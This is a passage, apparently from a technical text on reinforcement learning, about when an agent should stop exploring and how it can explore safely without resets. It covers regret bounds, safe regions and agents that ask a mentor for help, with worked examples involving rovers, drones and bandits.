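For long-run average reward, E3 competes only with the best policy among those whose average return settles within $H$ steps. This limit is needed because even the best policy can take a long time to reach a reward. For example, if a state with no reward leads to a permanently rewarding state with probability 0.001 per step, the best policy needs about 1,000 steps on average to get there, so no learner can do well sooner. With discounted reward, the agent cannot make up for early losses, because later rewards count for less. E3 therefore halts in some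 state and outputs a policy that is near-optimal from there onwards.

Both guarantees rely on visiting the same states repeatedly. A system with 20 on-off components has about a million states, and an agent may never see most of them twice. *Efficient Reinforcement Learning in Factored MDPs* extends E3 to systems whose components each depend on only a few others. The number of actions the extended algorithm needs is polynomial in the number of parameters. If each of the 20 components depends on three components, the agent has only 160 probabilities to learn per action. A drone's state is continuous, so it needs a test that does not count visits.

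### Comparing an optimistic and a pessimistic value

A confidence set supplies such a test. For each policy $\pi$, let $L_n(\pi)$ be its lowest expected reward under any model in the set after $n$ updates, and $U_n(\pi)$ its highest. Let $\hat\pi$ be the policy with the largest $L_n$. The agent stops exploring and uses $\hat\pi$ when

$$\max_\pi U_n(\pi)-\max_\pi L_n(\pi)\le\varepsilon .$$

If the confidence set contains the true dynamics, $\hat\pi$ is then within $\varepsilon$ of optimal:

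$$
\begin{aligned}
J(f^\star;\pi^\star)&\le U_n(\pi^\star)\le\max_\pi U_n(\pi),\\
J(f^\star;\hat\pi)&\ge L_n(\hat\pi)=\max_\pi L_n(\pi),\\
J(f^\star;\pi^\star)-J(f^\star;\hat\pi)&\le\max_\pi U_n(\pi)-\max_\pi L_n(\pi)\le\varepsilon .
\end{aligned}
$$

The proof depends on the system only through the bounds, so it holds for finite, linear and nonlinear dynamics. But the bounds must hold for all $n$ at once. If each bound had a separate 5 per cent chance of failing, an agent that repeated the test often enough would probably encounter one that fails and might stop too early.

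Suppose a robot can earn between 9.8 and 10.2 in one corridor and between −100 and 10.5 in another. The best optimistic value, 10.5, is only 0.7 above the best pessimistic value, 9.8, so with $\varepsilon=1$ the robot takes the first corridor and stops exploring. The wide uncertainty about the second corridor doesn't matter, because almost all of it lies below the least the robot can earn in the first.

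More generally, let $\pi^{\text{opt}}$ be the policy with the largest $U_n$. The best pessimistic value is at least $L_n(\pi^{\text{opt}})$, so the test succeeds at the latest when $U_n(\pi^{\text{opt}})-L_n(\pi^{\text{opt}})\le\varepsilon$. The model only has to be accurate along the path of $\pi^{\text{opt}}$, and an agent that follows this policy collects data there. Prajapat and colleagues build a version of the rule into their controller for safe learning.

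The rule can be very conservative because the two values may come from different models. In the scalar linear example with a true $a$ of 1, suppose the agent knows $a$ to within $\pm\Delta$. The lowest possible cost occurs at $a=1-\Delta$ and the best guaranteed cost at $a=1+\Delta$. They differ by about $2.9\,\Delta$, so a tolerance of 0.01 requires $\Delta\le0.0035$. But the controller designed for $a=1$ loses at most 0.01 for any true $a$ within 0.064 of 1. If the error falls as $1/\sqrt n$, the agent performs within the tolerance after about 240 measurements but needs about 84,000 to satisfy the rule, so it would never stop exploring in a run of 10,000 steps.

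A sharper test compares policies within one model at a time:

$$\max_{f\in\mathcal F_n}\Big[\max_\pi J(f;\pi)-J(f;\hat\pi)\Big]\le\varepsilon .$$

This is also sufficient because the true dynamics are one of the models in $\mathcal F_n$, and it keeps the quadratic advantage in the example. But the agent has to find the best policy for every model in the set, which is rarely feasible for nonlinear systems.

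Both tests need a value for $\varepsilon$. In the quadratic case, a natural choice is $1/\sqrt T$, which the calculation at the start gives as the loss per step when the agent stops exploring at the best time. For 10,000 steps, this is 0.01. With a much smaller $\varepsilon$, the agent loses more by exploring than it can recover.

### Stopping a search over settings

The bound-comparison rule is already in use in Bayesian optimisation without safety limits. Makarova, Shen and colleagues (2021), in *Automatic Termination for Hyperparameter Optimization*, apply it to hyperparameters, the settings that control how a machine learning model trains, such as its learning rate. The aim is to minimise the model's prediction error. A Gaussian process gives bounds on the error for every setting, and the search stops when

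$$\min_{\text{tried}}\text{upper bound}-\min_{\text{all}}\text{lower bound}$$

falls below a threshold.

The threshold for stopping the search is set from the data. The search minimises the error on a validation set, which is an estimate of the error on new data. If this estimate is off by at most $\varepsilon_{\text{st}}$ for every setting, and the chosen setting is within $r$ of the best validation error, then its true error is within $2\varepsilon_{\text{st}}+r$ of the best possible. Once $r$ is smaller than $\varepsilon_{\text{st}}$, further search can improve little.

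Ten-fold cross-validation trains the model ten times, leaving out a different tenth of the data each time. Makarova and colleagues estimate the variance of the average score as 0.21 times the variance between the ten scores. The threshold is the square root of that estimate, so if the scores have a standard deviation of 2 percentage points, it is about 0.9 points. An agent that learns dynamics could apply the same reasoning. A model error is hardly worth removing if it has a smaller effect than the errors in the agent's reward function or planner.

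The alternatives they tested are harder to set. One stops when the best result has not changed for 10, 30 or 50 rounds, regardless of the data. Another stops when the expected improvement falls below a threshold. The thresholds from the original work stopped the search too early on many of their problems, so they tried values between $10^{-9}$ and $10^{-17}$. They report that their own rule balanced final accuracy and computing time better. They also found that a longer search can make the result worse because it starts to overfit the validation set.

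*Stopping Bayesian Optimization with Probabilistic Regret Bounds* (Wilson, 2024) proposes stopping when some solution is within $\varepsilon$ of the optimum with probability at least $1-\delta$ under a Gaussian process model. This can be less conservative than comparing separate bounds on each solution's value. Suppose the estimates for two solutions have independent errors with a standard deviation of 0.1. Separate bounds of two standard deviations allow the difference to be off by 0.4, while two standard deviations of the difference are only 0.28. However, the probability can be wrong if the Gaussian process describes the unknown function poorly.

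Either method stops too early if the model is overconfident. A tuning algorithm has an advantage over a drone, though, because it can evaluate any setting next, however different it is from the last.

### The cost of committing

An agent that has stopped exploring and committed to one policy ignores whatever it could still learn. *On Explore-Then-Commit Strategies* (Garivier, Kaufmann and Lattimore, 2016) measures the resulting loss in a two-armed bandit, a problem with two actions and no state. In its example, a company shows visitors one of two website layouts. The usual approach is to show both equally often for a while and then commit to the better one.

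Let the average rewards of the two actions differ by $D$, with noise of variance 1. After $n$ tries of each, the probability of picking the wrong one falls roughly as $e^{-nD^2/4}$, much faster than the model errors at the start of this section. The best test is therefore short, and the regret grows only with the logarithm of $T$. For long runs, it approaches $\log(T)/D$ times a constant:

| | Test of fixed length | Test with a stopping rule | No separate test |
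|---|---|---|---|
| Agent knows $D$ | 4 | 1 | 0.5 |
| Agent does not know $D$ | no logarithmic regret | 4 | 2 |

For $D=0.2$ and $T=10{,}000$, the best fixed test tries each action 283 times. It picks the wrong action with a probability of just under 1 per cent, and the expected regret is about 73. The stopping rule ends the test when one action's total reward is ahead of the other's by

$$\frac{\log(TD^2)}{D},$$

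which is 30 in this case. It takes about 150 tries of each action on average and brings the regret down to about 35. The saving comes from clear cases, in which the lead builds up quickly and the agent can stop early.

An agent that never commits cuts the number of times it tries the worse action by another factor of two in the long run. It can use an upper confidence bound, picking at each step the action with the highest plausible average reward. It soon picks the better action almost every time, so its estimate of that action's average becomes very accurate. The ranking could then be wrong only if its estimate for the other action is too low by $D$. In an even test, both averages are uncertain, and errors of $D/2$ in each are enough to reverse the ranking, so the test needs twice as many tries of the worse action to rule out a reversal.

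Simulations with $D=0.2$ broadly confirmed the ranking for long runs. But on short runs, a test with a stopping rule did very well, and the adaptive rules overtook it only when $TD^2$ was much larger than 10, which for $D=0.2$ means runs much longer than 250 steps.

The result also depends on the agent splitting its trials evenly between actions during the test. Without this condition, an agent that follows an upper confidence bound and never commits would still formally qualify as explore-then-commit, with an infinite stopping time. *On Explore-Then-Commit Strategies* acknowledges this, and *Instance-dependent sequential limits as an exact information ledger* (2026) repeats the caveat when it restates the bounds. The disadvantage can shrink with more actions. If nine of ten actions are equally inferior, the best known test has a regret at most a third higher than the theoretical limit.

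Garivier and colleagues regard the loss in such a simple problem as a strong sign that commitment is also suboptimal in harder ones. The size of the loss may differ, though. In the bandit, the agent learns about the better action just by using it, but dynamical systems vary in how much an agent learns without deliberately exploring.

### Exploration that fades

An agent can also explore less and less often without ever stopping. In the quadratic calculation, suppose it has taken $\sqrt{2t}$ exploratory steps by time $t$, spread over the run. For $T=10{,}000$, exploration adds about 141 to the loss and model error adds another 141. The total of about 283 is higher than the 200 from stopping at the best time, because the agent gathers information later. But this schedule doesn't depend on $T$. If the run continues to a million steps, the total loss is about 2,830, compared with 10,100 for an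 agent that stopped exploring after 100 steps.

In linear systems, the agent can do this by adding random noise to the action of its current controller. Noise of variance $s^2$ costs an amount proportional to $s^2$ per step and leaves an estimation error of order $1/(s\sqrt T)$ after $T$ steps. Mania and colleagues use the quadratic gap to obtain a regret of order

$$\frac{1}{s^2}+T s^2 .$$

The best noise variance falls as $t^{-1/2}$, and the regret grows as $\sqrt T$, up to logarithmic factors. With the robust controller of Dean and colleagues, which has a linear gap, the noise variance falls only as $t^{-1/3}$, and the regret bound grows as $T^{2/3}$. The stopping-time calculation gave the same two rates.

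Simchowitz and Foster (2020), in *Naive Exploration is Optimal for Online LQR*, prove that no method can improve on $\sqrt T$. Faradonbeh and colleagues had conjectured that logarithmic regret was possible, as it is in many problems with a similarly curved loss. The obstacle is the same as in the earlier scalar example: under the optimal controller $u=K^\star x$, the systems $(A,B)$ and $(A-MK^\star,\,B+M)$ produce identical data for any matrix $M$, although their best controllers generally differ. To tell them apart, the agent has to deviate from $K^\star$. If its squared deviations add up to $S$, they cost an amount of order $S$ and leave a squared error of order $1/S$. The total is of order

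$$S+\frac TS,$$

which is never less than $2\sqrt T$.

The lower bound is local, meaning that for every sufficiently regular system and every algorithm, there is a nearby system on which the algorithm has at least this regret. An algorithm designed for one system could do better on it, but only by doing worse on nearby systems.

Simchowitz and Foster match the bound with a simple algorithm. It requires an initial controller that keeps the system stable. It then works in phases, each twice as long as the last, and at the start of each phase it fits a new model and computes the certainty-equivalent controller. During a phase of length $\tau$, it adds noise of variance $\sqrt{d_x/\tau}$ to each action, where $d_x$ is the number of state components. With $d_u$ action components, the regret is of order

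$$\sqrt{d_u^2\,d_x\,T}.$$

An agent that stops exploring should keep refitting its model to its ordinary data, because the system's own disturbances still let it estimate the combination $A+BK$. Only the remaining $d_x d_u$ directions need deliberate noise. In a system with 50 state components and 2 action components, the bound would be about five times as large without the doubling schedule.

In linear systems with quadratic cost, a well-timed stop and fading noise can both achieve the $\sqrt T$ rate, but with fading noise the agent doesn't have to choose when to stop. Random noise is less suitable for nonlinear systems like the earlier example with the ten bumps.

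### Optimism without a stopping point

NEORL, the algorithm of Sukhija and colleagues, explores nonlinear systems by planning with the most favourable model in the confidence set. On a single run, it repeats four steps:

1. Find the policy and the model in the confidence set that together give the lowest average cost.
2. Run this policy for a set number of steps.
3. Update the confidence set with the new data.
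4. Double the number of steps and start again from the current state.

An optimistic agent explores less over time without needing a noise schedule. If the optimistic policy performs as well as its model predicted, the agent has found a good policy. If it performs worse, the agent learns from the data where the model was too favourable, and the confidence set shrinks there. Once the set is so small that optimism barely changes the policy, the agent is almost purely exploiting.

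In the notation used earlier for confidence sets, the regret is with high probability at most

$$C_1\sqrt{\beta_T\,\gamma_T\,T}+C_2\log_2\!\Big(\frac{T}{H_0}+1\Big),$$

where $\gamma_T$ is the maximum information gain, $H_0$ the length of the first phase, and $C_1$ and $C_2$ depend on the system. Since $\beta_T$ grows in proportion to $\gamma_T$, the first term is of order $\gamma_T\sqrt T$. For the squared exponential kernel, this is $\sqrt T$ times a power of $\log T$. For rougher kernels, $\gamma_T$ may grow as fast as $\sqrt T$ or faster, and the bound then no longer shows that the average loss vanishes.

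The proof requires continuous dynamics and policies, independent Gaussian noise, a known limit on the norm of the dynamics, and the bounded energy described at the beginning. It also requires a minimum time between policy changes, because switching quickly between two stabilising controllers can make a system unstable. If the upper and lower limits on the energy function differ by a factor of 10, and the energy shrinks by at least 10 per cent per step, apart from a constant, each policy must run for at least 22 steps. With doubling, the agent changes its policy about nine times in 10,000 steps.

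In the experiments, Sukhija and colleagues replaced the doubling phases with phases of fixed length, and the search for the best long-run policy with model predictive control. To find the favourable model, the planner treats the model error as an additional action:

$$x_{h+1}=\mu(x_h,u_h)+\sqrt{\beta}\,\sigma(x_h,u_h)\,v_h+\eta_h .$$

The agent can choose each component of $v_h$ between −1 and 1, so it can shift the predicted next state anywhere within the confidence bounds. On the real system, it carries out only $u_h$.

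The experiments covered seven simulated systems, from a pendulum to a soft robotic arm with 58 state components, and each was repeated ten times without resets. NEORL approached the optimal average cost on all of them. An agent that planned with the mean model failed on the pendulum and on a task where a weak car must rock back and forth to climb a hill, and it was unstable on two other systems. Two methods that used randomly sampled models did better but also failed on the hill. The car gets almost no reward before it reaches the top, so an agent that doesn't deliberately explore has little incentive to climb.

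These results support optimism on a single run, but they don't test the regret bound, because the simplified algorithm doesn't satisfy the bound's conditions. Most of the experiments also used groups of neural networks instead of Gaussian processes.

Sukhija and colleagues contrast their regret bound with the $T^{2/3}$ bound of an earlier method by Lale and colleagues, which first explores and then acts greedily on its model. The comparison doesn't prove that stopping exploration is worse in nonlinear systems, because the two bounds use different assumptions and benchmarks, and Sukhija and colleagues leave lower bounds on NEORL's regret to future work.

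### When a definite stop is useful

A separate exploration phase is better when only the final controller matters, as Wagenmaker and colleagues showed for linear systems. For example, if a manufacturer tunes one drone and copies its controller to a thousand others, the reward lost during tuning hardly matters.

Exploration may also need something that the agent cannot keep, such as a supervising engineer, extra sensors or a rented test site. Each extra day then has a fixed cost, however small the experiments are, so the agent needs a test for when another day is no longer worth paying for. It also needs a stopping test if someone has to inspect and approve the controller before use, because every later change to the controller would need a new approval.

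An agent that reduces its exploration gradually can still make one definite decision, which is when to start using a learned controller. The algorithm of Simchowitz and Foster starts with the controller it was given and switches to learned ones only when it can guarantee that they are reliable. In the scalar example with $a=1$, their simplified theorem requires an error below about 0.0017, almost three times the limit from the theorem of Mania and colleagues. Its bound on the gap, about 6,700 times the squared error, is also much tighter, though still far above the true value. If the error falls as $1/\sqrt n$, the agent needs about 360,000 measurements to meet the condition, so an engineer would probably switch much earlier, without the guarantee.

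Fading noise can also remain large for a long time. If its variance falls as $t^{-1/2}$, its standard deviation is still a tenth of the initial value after 10,000 steps and about 3 per cent after a million. In open air, a drone with this noise uses a little extra energy. Close to a wall, a single large draw could cause a collision. Gaussian noise has no upper limit, so the drone would have to cut off the largest draws or switch the noise off.

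## What safety requires when there are no resets

The stopping rules above assume that the agent can carry on after a bad experiment, but without resets, one mistake can make that impossible. Suppose a robot earns 0.5 per step in a corridor and has never opened the hatch at the far end. The hatch leads either to a room where the robot would earn 1 per step or to a shaft with no reward and no exit. If the robot opens the hatch at step $k$ of a run of length $T$, it loses $0.5\,k$ in the room case, because it waited, and $0.5\,(T-k)$ in the shaft case, because it fell in. The two losses add up to $0.5\,T$ for every $k$, and choosing $k$ at random doesn't change their expected sum. Every rule therefore has an expected loss of at least $T/4$ in one of the two cases, which is at least 0.25 per step however long the run.

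*Delegative Reinforcement Learning* (Kosoy, 2019) gives an even simpler pair of worlds. In each, one action earns a reward of 1 per step for as long as the agent repeats it, and the other leads to a state with no reward and no exit. The worlds differ only in which action is which, so the agent has to guess on its first step.

The argument has four premises. The robot considers both worlds possible. It can tell them apart only by opening the hatch, so it learns nothing from another thousand steps in the corridor. The fall is permanent. The benchmark is the best policy for the true world from the start of the run. Much of reinforcement learning theory drops the premise that the fall is permanent. With resets, the robot opens the hatch once, loses at most one episode and learns which world it is in. Other work assumes ergodicity, which means that a suitable policy leads from any state to any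 other. This rules out a permanent fall.

A Bayesian prior does not remove the trap. If the robot assigns a 90 per cent probability to the room being there, opening the hatch at once maximises its expected reward but carries a 10 per cent chance of losing the robot. A state-wise constraint with an accepted failure probability of 5 per cent rules this out, so the robot stays in the corridor and gives up half the possible reward whenever the room is real.

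### A benchmark that forgives mistakes

One way out is to compare the agent only with what is still possible from its current position. E3's guarantee for discounted reward is of this kind, because it promises a near-optimal policy from the state in which the algorithm halts. Cohen, Catt and Hutter (2020), in *Curiosity Killed or Incapacitated the Cat and the Asymptotically Optimal Agent*, examine such a benchmark in a very general setting. The environment never restarts, pays between 0 and 1 per step, and can follow any probability distribution that a computer could calculate. An agent is strongly asymptotically optimal if, in every such environment and with probability 1,

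$$V^\star_t-V^\pi_t\to0,$$

where $V^\star_t$ is the value of the best policy from the agent's situation at time $t$ and $V^\pi_t$ is the value of the agent's own policy. A robot at the bottom of the shaft meets this definition, because the best policy from there earns nothing either.

An agent that is optimal in this sense has to keep trying everything, because however long it has observed its environment, its data still fit some possible environment that gives more reward for a course of action it has stopped testing. If each test carries a 1 per cent risk of destruction, the agent has only a 0.7 per cent chance of surviving 500 tests. Cohen and colleagues prove that every conceivable event, including the agent's destruction, either happens or becomes inaccessible, meaning that from some time on the agent never again has a recognisable opportunity to cause it with more than a negligible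 probability. They call an agent that can no longer destroy itself incapacitated, because a capable agent in the real world would have to lose a great deal of ability to reach that state. The proof assumes that the agent's reward never settles near the maximum, since the agent could then stop exploring.

The theorem applies to agents that cannot exclude any computable environment in advance. It doesn't apply to a drone whose model assumes smooth dynamics, because that assumption excludes some environments. The theorem does show that the weaker benchmark offers no protection. Kosoy makes a similar objection to a common regret measure that divides the run into intervals and takes all earlier mistakes as given. Algorithms with low regret by this measure across sufficiently general environments eventually enter every trap they encounter.

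### Asking for help

An adviser who knows the traps gives the agent another way to tell the worlds apart. In Kosoy's setting, the agent either acts itself or delegates the step to the adviser and observes what the adviser does. In every state, the adviser must avoid actions that destroy long-run value and must take a long-run optimal action with probability above some $p$. The adviser can be quite bad at the task. For example, if all actions are safe, an adviser who picks among them at random qualifies for a small enough $p$.

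Let $p$ be 0.1 in the example with the hatch. If the adviser opens the hatch even once, the robot knows that the hatch isn't a trap. If the room were there, the probability that the adviser would leave the hatch closed 44 times in a row would be less than 1 per cent. After 44 such delegations, the robot can give up on the hatch, and if it is wrong, it loses reward but stays safe.

Kosoy's algorithm extends this reasoning to a finite list of hypotheses about the dynamics and the adviser. It draws a hypothesis according to its current probability and follows the best policy for that hypothesis over a fixed number of steps. It delegates to the adviser whenever, under some remaining hypothesis, the adviser would never take the planned action. It discards hypotheses that have become very improbable, since even one could otherwise keep it delegating.

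With a discount factor $\gamma$, the effective length of the run is $1/(1-\gamma)$. The regret is then at most of order

$$\Big(\frac{1}{1-\gamma}\Big)^{3/4},$$

and the number of delegations is of order $(1/(1-\gamma))^{1/4}$. For an effective length of 10,000 steps, these expressions are 1,000 and 10. The other factors in the bounds are large, however. With two hypotheses, four actions and $p=0.1$, and with the unspecified constant set to 1, the regret bound falls below the largest possible loss only for runs longer than about 600 steps. With 100 hypotheses, this takes more than $6\times10^{13}$ steps. The theorem proves that occasional help makes learning possible in a world with traps, but it doesn't show that ten requests are enough.

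Adding up losses is also an awkward way to score an agent that can fail only once. *Avoiding Catastrophe in Online Learning by Asking for Help* (Plaut, Zhu and Russell, 2024) defines each round's payoff as the chance of avoiding catastrophe in that round, and multiplies the payoffs to get the overall chance. If the chance is 99.9 per cent in each round, the overall chance is 37 per cent after 1,000 rounds and 0.005 per cent after 10,000, so longer runs need a lower risk per round.

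Plaut and colleagues prove that, in general, any algorithm either queries its mentor constantly or is nearly certain to cause a catastrophe. If the mentor's behaviour in one situation reveals nothing about the next, the agent can never safely stop asking. But if the mentor's policy belongs to a class that the agent could learn from ordinary, harmless mistakes, they give an algorithm whose regret and query rate both approach zero as the run gets longer.

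Mentee, an agent designed by Cohen and colleagues, leaves exploration entirely to a mentor and defers more often when it expects to learn more. In the limit, it performs at least as well as the mentor, and its probability of deferring goes to zero. In a simple simulated environment with traps and a weak mentor, it outperformed both the mentor and existing asymptotically optimal agents. Mentee's guarantee is relative to the mentor, so a mentor who never opens the hatch may leave the agent in the corridor. Kosoy can compare an agent with the optimal policy because the adviser sometimes takes the optimal action.

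All three methods need someone who already knows how to avoid disaster. That person must also be able to step in when asked, which is hard to arrange for a drone flying at speed. An agent without an adviser must instead start in a region it knows is safe, and it must be able to infer something about the states outside that region from measurements taken inside it.

### Returnability

Before it leaves the known region, the agent needs a way back. Moldovan and Abbeel (2012), in *Safe Exploration in Markov Decision Processes*, compare this with a novice flying a model helicopter, who stays so low that the machine will land safely if he simply shuts it down. Their agent starts from a home state $x_0$, follows an outbound policy, and receives a recall signal at a random time $\tau$. The outbound policy is safe at level $q$ if there is a return policy $\pi_r$ for which

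$$\mathbb E\big[\Pr(\text{the agent reaches } x_0 \text{ from } x_\tau \text{ under } f \text{ and } \pi_r)\big]\ge q .$$

The expectation covers the outbound trip and the agent's beliefs about the dynamics $f$.

The return policy must be the same for every $f$, because the agent doesn't know which $f$ is true. Suppose the way home leads left in half of the possible worlds and up in the other half, and a wrong turn is fatal. Then a way home exists in every world, but the agent has only an even chance of taking it.

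Planning with the average model is also dangerous. Suppose a gate on the way home is either always open or always locked, with equal probability. In the average model, each attempt to pass succeeds half the time, so ten attempts get the agent home with a probability of 99.9 per cent. In reality, repeated attempts don't help, and the probability of getting home stays at 50 per cent.

A list of safe states is not enough either, because the risk depends on how often the agent visits them. If a bridge has a 1 per cent chance of collapsing at each crossing, the agent can cross once at a safety level of 0.98, but its chance of surviving 100 crossings is 37 per cent.

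Deciding whether a safe policy exists is NP-hard, which means that no known method solves every case in polynomial time. Moldovan and Abbeel show this with 3SAT, the problem of deciding whether a list of clauses such as "A or not B or C" can all be made true by some choice of true and false for the variables. They turn each clause into a stage of the agent's route home, with three possible states, one per term. The agent can leave a state only if its term is true, and it considers all truth values equally likely. It then has a positive chance of getting home exactly when the clauses can all be true together. The problem is hard because a single unknown affects several parts of the route. But safe exploration usually needs such connections, since they let the agent learn about a state before it goes there.

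Moldovan and Abbeel therefore replace the exact constraint with a stricter one that the agent can compute. The agent plans with the average model after all, but pays a penalty for each uncertain move. If a move either always works or never does, and works with probability $p$, the penalty is $2p(1-p)$. For a gate that is open with probability 0.9, the penalty is 0.18 per attempt, and the estimated probability $v$ of getting home satisfies

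$$v=0.9+0.1\,v-0.18,$$

which gives $v=0.8$. The true probability is 0.9, and the average model without a penalty would give 1. The stricter constraint thus overestimates the risk by a factor of two in this example, as Moldovan and Abbeel also found in their grid worlds. The agent first computes the return policy with the highest estimated probability of success, then the best exploration policy that keeps to the safety level. Both are standard planning problems that it can solve efficiently, and it repeats them after every step.

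In the grid worlds, each square has a height from 1 to 5. The agent can climb at most one level per move but can descend any cliff, and it sees the heights of neighbouring squares. An explorer without a safety constraint soon drops into a pit it cannot climb out of, so the safe explorer uncovered a larger share of randomly generated worlds.

Moldovan and Abbeel also simulated a rover on a 2-by-1-kilometre area of Mars for 15,000 steps. The rover could descend slopes of up to 45 degrees but climb only 5 degrees, so craters were traps. They measured exploration by how much the rover reduced the entropy, or total uncertainty, of its terrain model.

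| Safety level $q$ | Reduction in entropy |
|---|---|
| 0.98 | 7,680 |
| 0.90 | 12,660 |
| 0.70 | 35,975 |
| No constraint | 3,214 |

The unconstrained rover promptly got stuck in a crater, and a rover that applied the 0.98 level to the average model did just as badly. At a level of 1, safe exploration was impossible. These results come from a single area. The level also limits only the risk of each plan, because the algorithm treats the rover's current position as its new home whenever it replans, so a 2 per cent risk per plan could add up over a run of 15,000 steps.

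An agent that must be safe throughout a run needs a stricter form of returnability. At every moment, it must have a plan that leads back to its safe set under every model in the confidence set.

### Growing a certified region

To explore further, the agent has to enlarge the region in which it can guarantee safety. SafeOpt does this for machine settings, and SafeMDP, developed by Turchetta and colleagues in 2016, extends the method to an agent that has to travel. Wachi and Sui (2020), in *Safe Reinforcement Learning in Constrained Markov Decision Processes*, build on both. Their agent knows how its moves change its position but doesn't know the safety function $g(x)$, which must stay at or above a threshold $h$. A Gaussian process gives a lower bound $l_n(x)$ on $g$. The agent adds a state $x$ to its certified region if it meets three conditions:

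1. For some certified state $x'$, $l_n(x')-L\,|x-x'|\ge h$, where $L$ is the Lipschitz constant of $g$.
2. The agent can reach $x$ in one move from the certified region.
3. From $x$, it can return to the certified region through states that meet the first condition.

Suppose a rover drives in a straight line over a frozen lake. It needs ice at least 10 centimetres thick and knows that the thickness changes by at most 2 centimetres per metre. At the start, it measures 20 centimetres. The ice can't be too thin within $(20-10)/2=5$ metres, so the rover drives 5 metres and measures again. If its measurements are exact, it proceeds as follows.

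| Position (m) | Thickness (cm) | Certified up to (m) |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 20 | 5 |
| 5 | 18 | 9 |
| 9 | 14 | 11 |
| 11 | 12 | 12 |
| 12 | 11 | 12.5 |

Beyond 5 metres, the ice gets thinner by 1 centimetre per metre, so it becomes unsafe just after 13 metres. Each measurement halves the remaining distance to the 13-metre point, so the rover never reaches it. If its measurements can be off by half a centimetre, it can certify at most the first 12.5 metres.

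If the rover wrongly assumes a limit of 0.5 centimetres per metre, it certifies 20 metres from the starting point and breaks through. An overcautious limit of 10 centimetres per metre only shortens its first stretches to a metre or less. But if the rover moves in whole metres, as on a grid, it gets stuck after one metre, because the ice there is 19.6 centimetres thick and the rover can certify only another 96 centimetres.

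Wachi and Sui send the rover to measure at expanders, which are certified states where a favourable measurement could certify new states. Among these, it picks the one with the widest confidence interval. With high probability, it visits only safe states, and after enough steps it has certified every state that it could certify if it knew $g$ to within a tolerance $\varepsilon$. The bound on the number of steps grows in proportion to the number of states and the longest travel time between two of them, and with $1/\varepsilon^2$. On a fully safe grid of 40 by 30 cells, the number of states times the longest travel time is about 80,000.

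### The best policy within reach

Suppose that the ice is too thin between 13 and 16 metres but thick beyond, and that the rover could earn ten times as much on the far side. It can never cross, however much it measures. If the benchmark included the far side, the regret of any safe algorithm for a rover that has to drive would grow in proportion to the length of the run, as in the example with the hatch. Wachi and Sui therefore compare their agent with the best policy inside the largest region that an agent could certify from the same starting set with tolerance $\varepsilon$. This benchmark is fair because it leaves out only the reward that no agent with the same starting set, Lipschitz constant and tolerance could obtain under the three conditions above.

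A rover that performs perfectly on the near side therefore has zero regret against this benchmark, even though it forgoes 90 per cent of the reward available on the lake. The benchmark can also exclude a region that is safely connected. If the ice between 13 and 16 metres were 10.3 centimetres thick throughout, the whole route would be safe, but a rover with a measurement error of half a centimetre still couldn't certify it as safe. A more accurate sensor, a second starting point or a camera that sees ahead would enlarge the benchmark, but more time on the ice would not.

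Requiring a way back can also exclude good states. A rover might be able to work safely forever on level ground at the foot of a cliff, but never climb back up. State-wise safety requires only a known controller that can keep the system within its constraints forever, not a return to the old region. Without a model of the ground below, the rover has no such controller for it, so it has to stay where it can still turn back.

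### When to stop enlarging the region

SafeMDP and the methods derived from it stop enlarging the safe region when the confidence intervals at all expanders are narrower than $\varepsilon$. This rule does not depend on reward, so the rover may spend days surveying ice that it doesn't need to visit.

Wachi and Sui add an early-stopping test, a form of the bound-comparison rule in which safety is also uncertain. The agent plans in an imaginary world that favours leaving the certified region. In this world, every state that could still turn out to be safe is safe, states outside the region have the highest rewards consistent with the data, and certified states have the lowest. If the best plan in this world leads from every certified state to another certified state, nothing the agent could discover outside would justify leaving. The agent then stops enlarging the region and optimises its reward,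 which it may still need to learn, among the states that this plan visits.

Because the condition covers every certified state, whether the agent stops can depend on how much it discounts the future. Suppose the reward per step is at least 0.8 in one certified cell, at least 0.5 in the others, and at most 0.7 in unexplored cells. At the edge of the region, five steps from the best cell, the agent compares the lower bound on the value of walking back to that cell with the upper bound on the value of stepping outside. With a discount factor of 0.9, these are 6.8 and 7.0, so it keeps exploring. With a discount factor of 0.99, they are 78.5 and 70, so it stops.

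Wachi and Sui prove that the policy remains near-optimal relative to the reachable benchmark when exploration stops early. They also offer a more practical version that weights each uncertain state by its probability of being safe. This version stops exploring sooner but lacks the near-optimality guarantee.

They tested both versions on a 40 by 30 grid of real elevation data from Mars. Slopes steeper than 25 degrees counted as unsafe. The table gives the total reward, including what was earned during exploration, as a share of what an agent with full knowledge earned.

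| Method | Reward |
|---|---|
| Practical early stopping | 0.81 |
| Early stopping with guarantee | 0.78 |
| Same algorithm without early stopping | 0.49 |
| SafeMDP | 0.34 |

The large gain shows that most of the surveying had little value for the task. None of the agents took an unsafe action, but Wachi and Sui used a fixed width for the confidence intervals instead of the larger value from their theorem. The safety result is evidence about these simulations and doesn't test the guarantee.

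### Known dynamics, unknown constraints

A car can't jump from cell to cell and may need many metres to turn round. *Safe Guaranteed Exploration for Non-linear Systems* (Prajapat, Köhler and colleagues, 2024) extends safe exploration to such systems, in one continuous run. The agent knows its dynamics exactly but has to learn the constraint, such as the location of obstacles, from noisy measurements at the places it visits.

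The agent plans a trajectory that starts in its safe set, passes through a point where the confidence width of the constraint is at least $\varepsilon$, and ends in the safe set within a fixed time. The whole trajectory must satisfy the constraint even at the lower confidence bound. The agent moves to that point, takes a measurement and updates its bounds. When no such trajectory remains, exploration is complete.

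Exploration must end for the same reason that surprises run out. The agent measures only where the width is at least $\varepsilon$, so the number $n$ of measurements satisfies

$$n\,\varepsilon^2\le C\,\beta_n\gamma_n,$$

where $\beta_n$ and $\gamma_n$ are as before and $C$ depends only on the noise. This limits $n$ if $\beta_n\gamma_n$ grows more slowly than $n$. The limit doesn't depend on how finely anyone divides the space into cells, unlike the bound of Wachi and Sui. The agent is also free to measure any point with enough uncertainty, so it doesn't have to cross the whole region to reach the most uncertain one.

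In the basic version, the agent returns to the safe set after each measurement instead of being reset. In SageMPC, the main algorithm, it replans from where it took the measurement. It always has at least one valid plan, because the rest of the old trajectory still leads back to the safe set and new data can only widen the region it considers safe. If it finds no informative point on a new route from its current position, it follows the old plan back to the safe set and sets out again.

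Some systems cannot explore fully in this way. Prajapat and colleagues describe a pendulum that can rotate only counter-clockwise, with an obstacle somewhere on its path. The pendulum would have to come close to the obstacle to locate it, but then could not turn back, so a safe agent leaves that part of the circle unexplored. Prajapat and colleagues exclude such systems by assumption and show that systems that can move locally in any direction, including cars and drones, satisfy the assumption.

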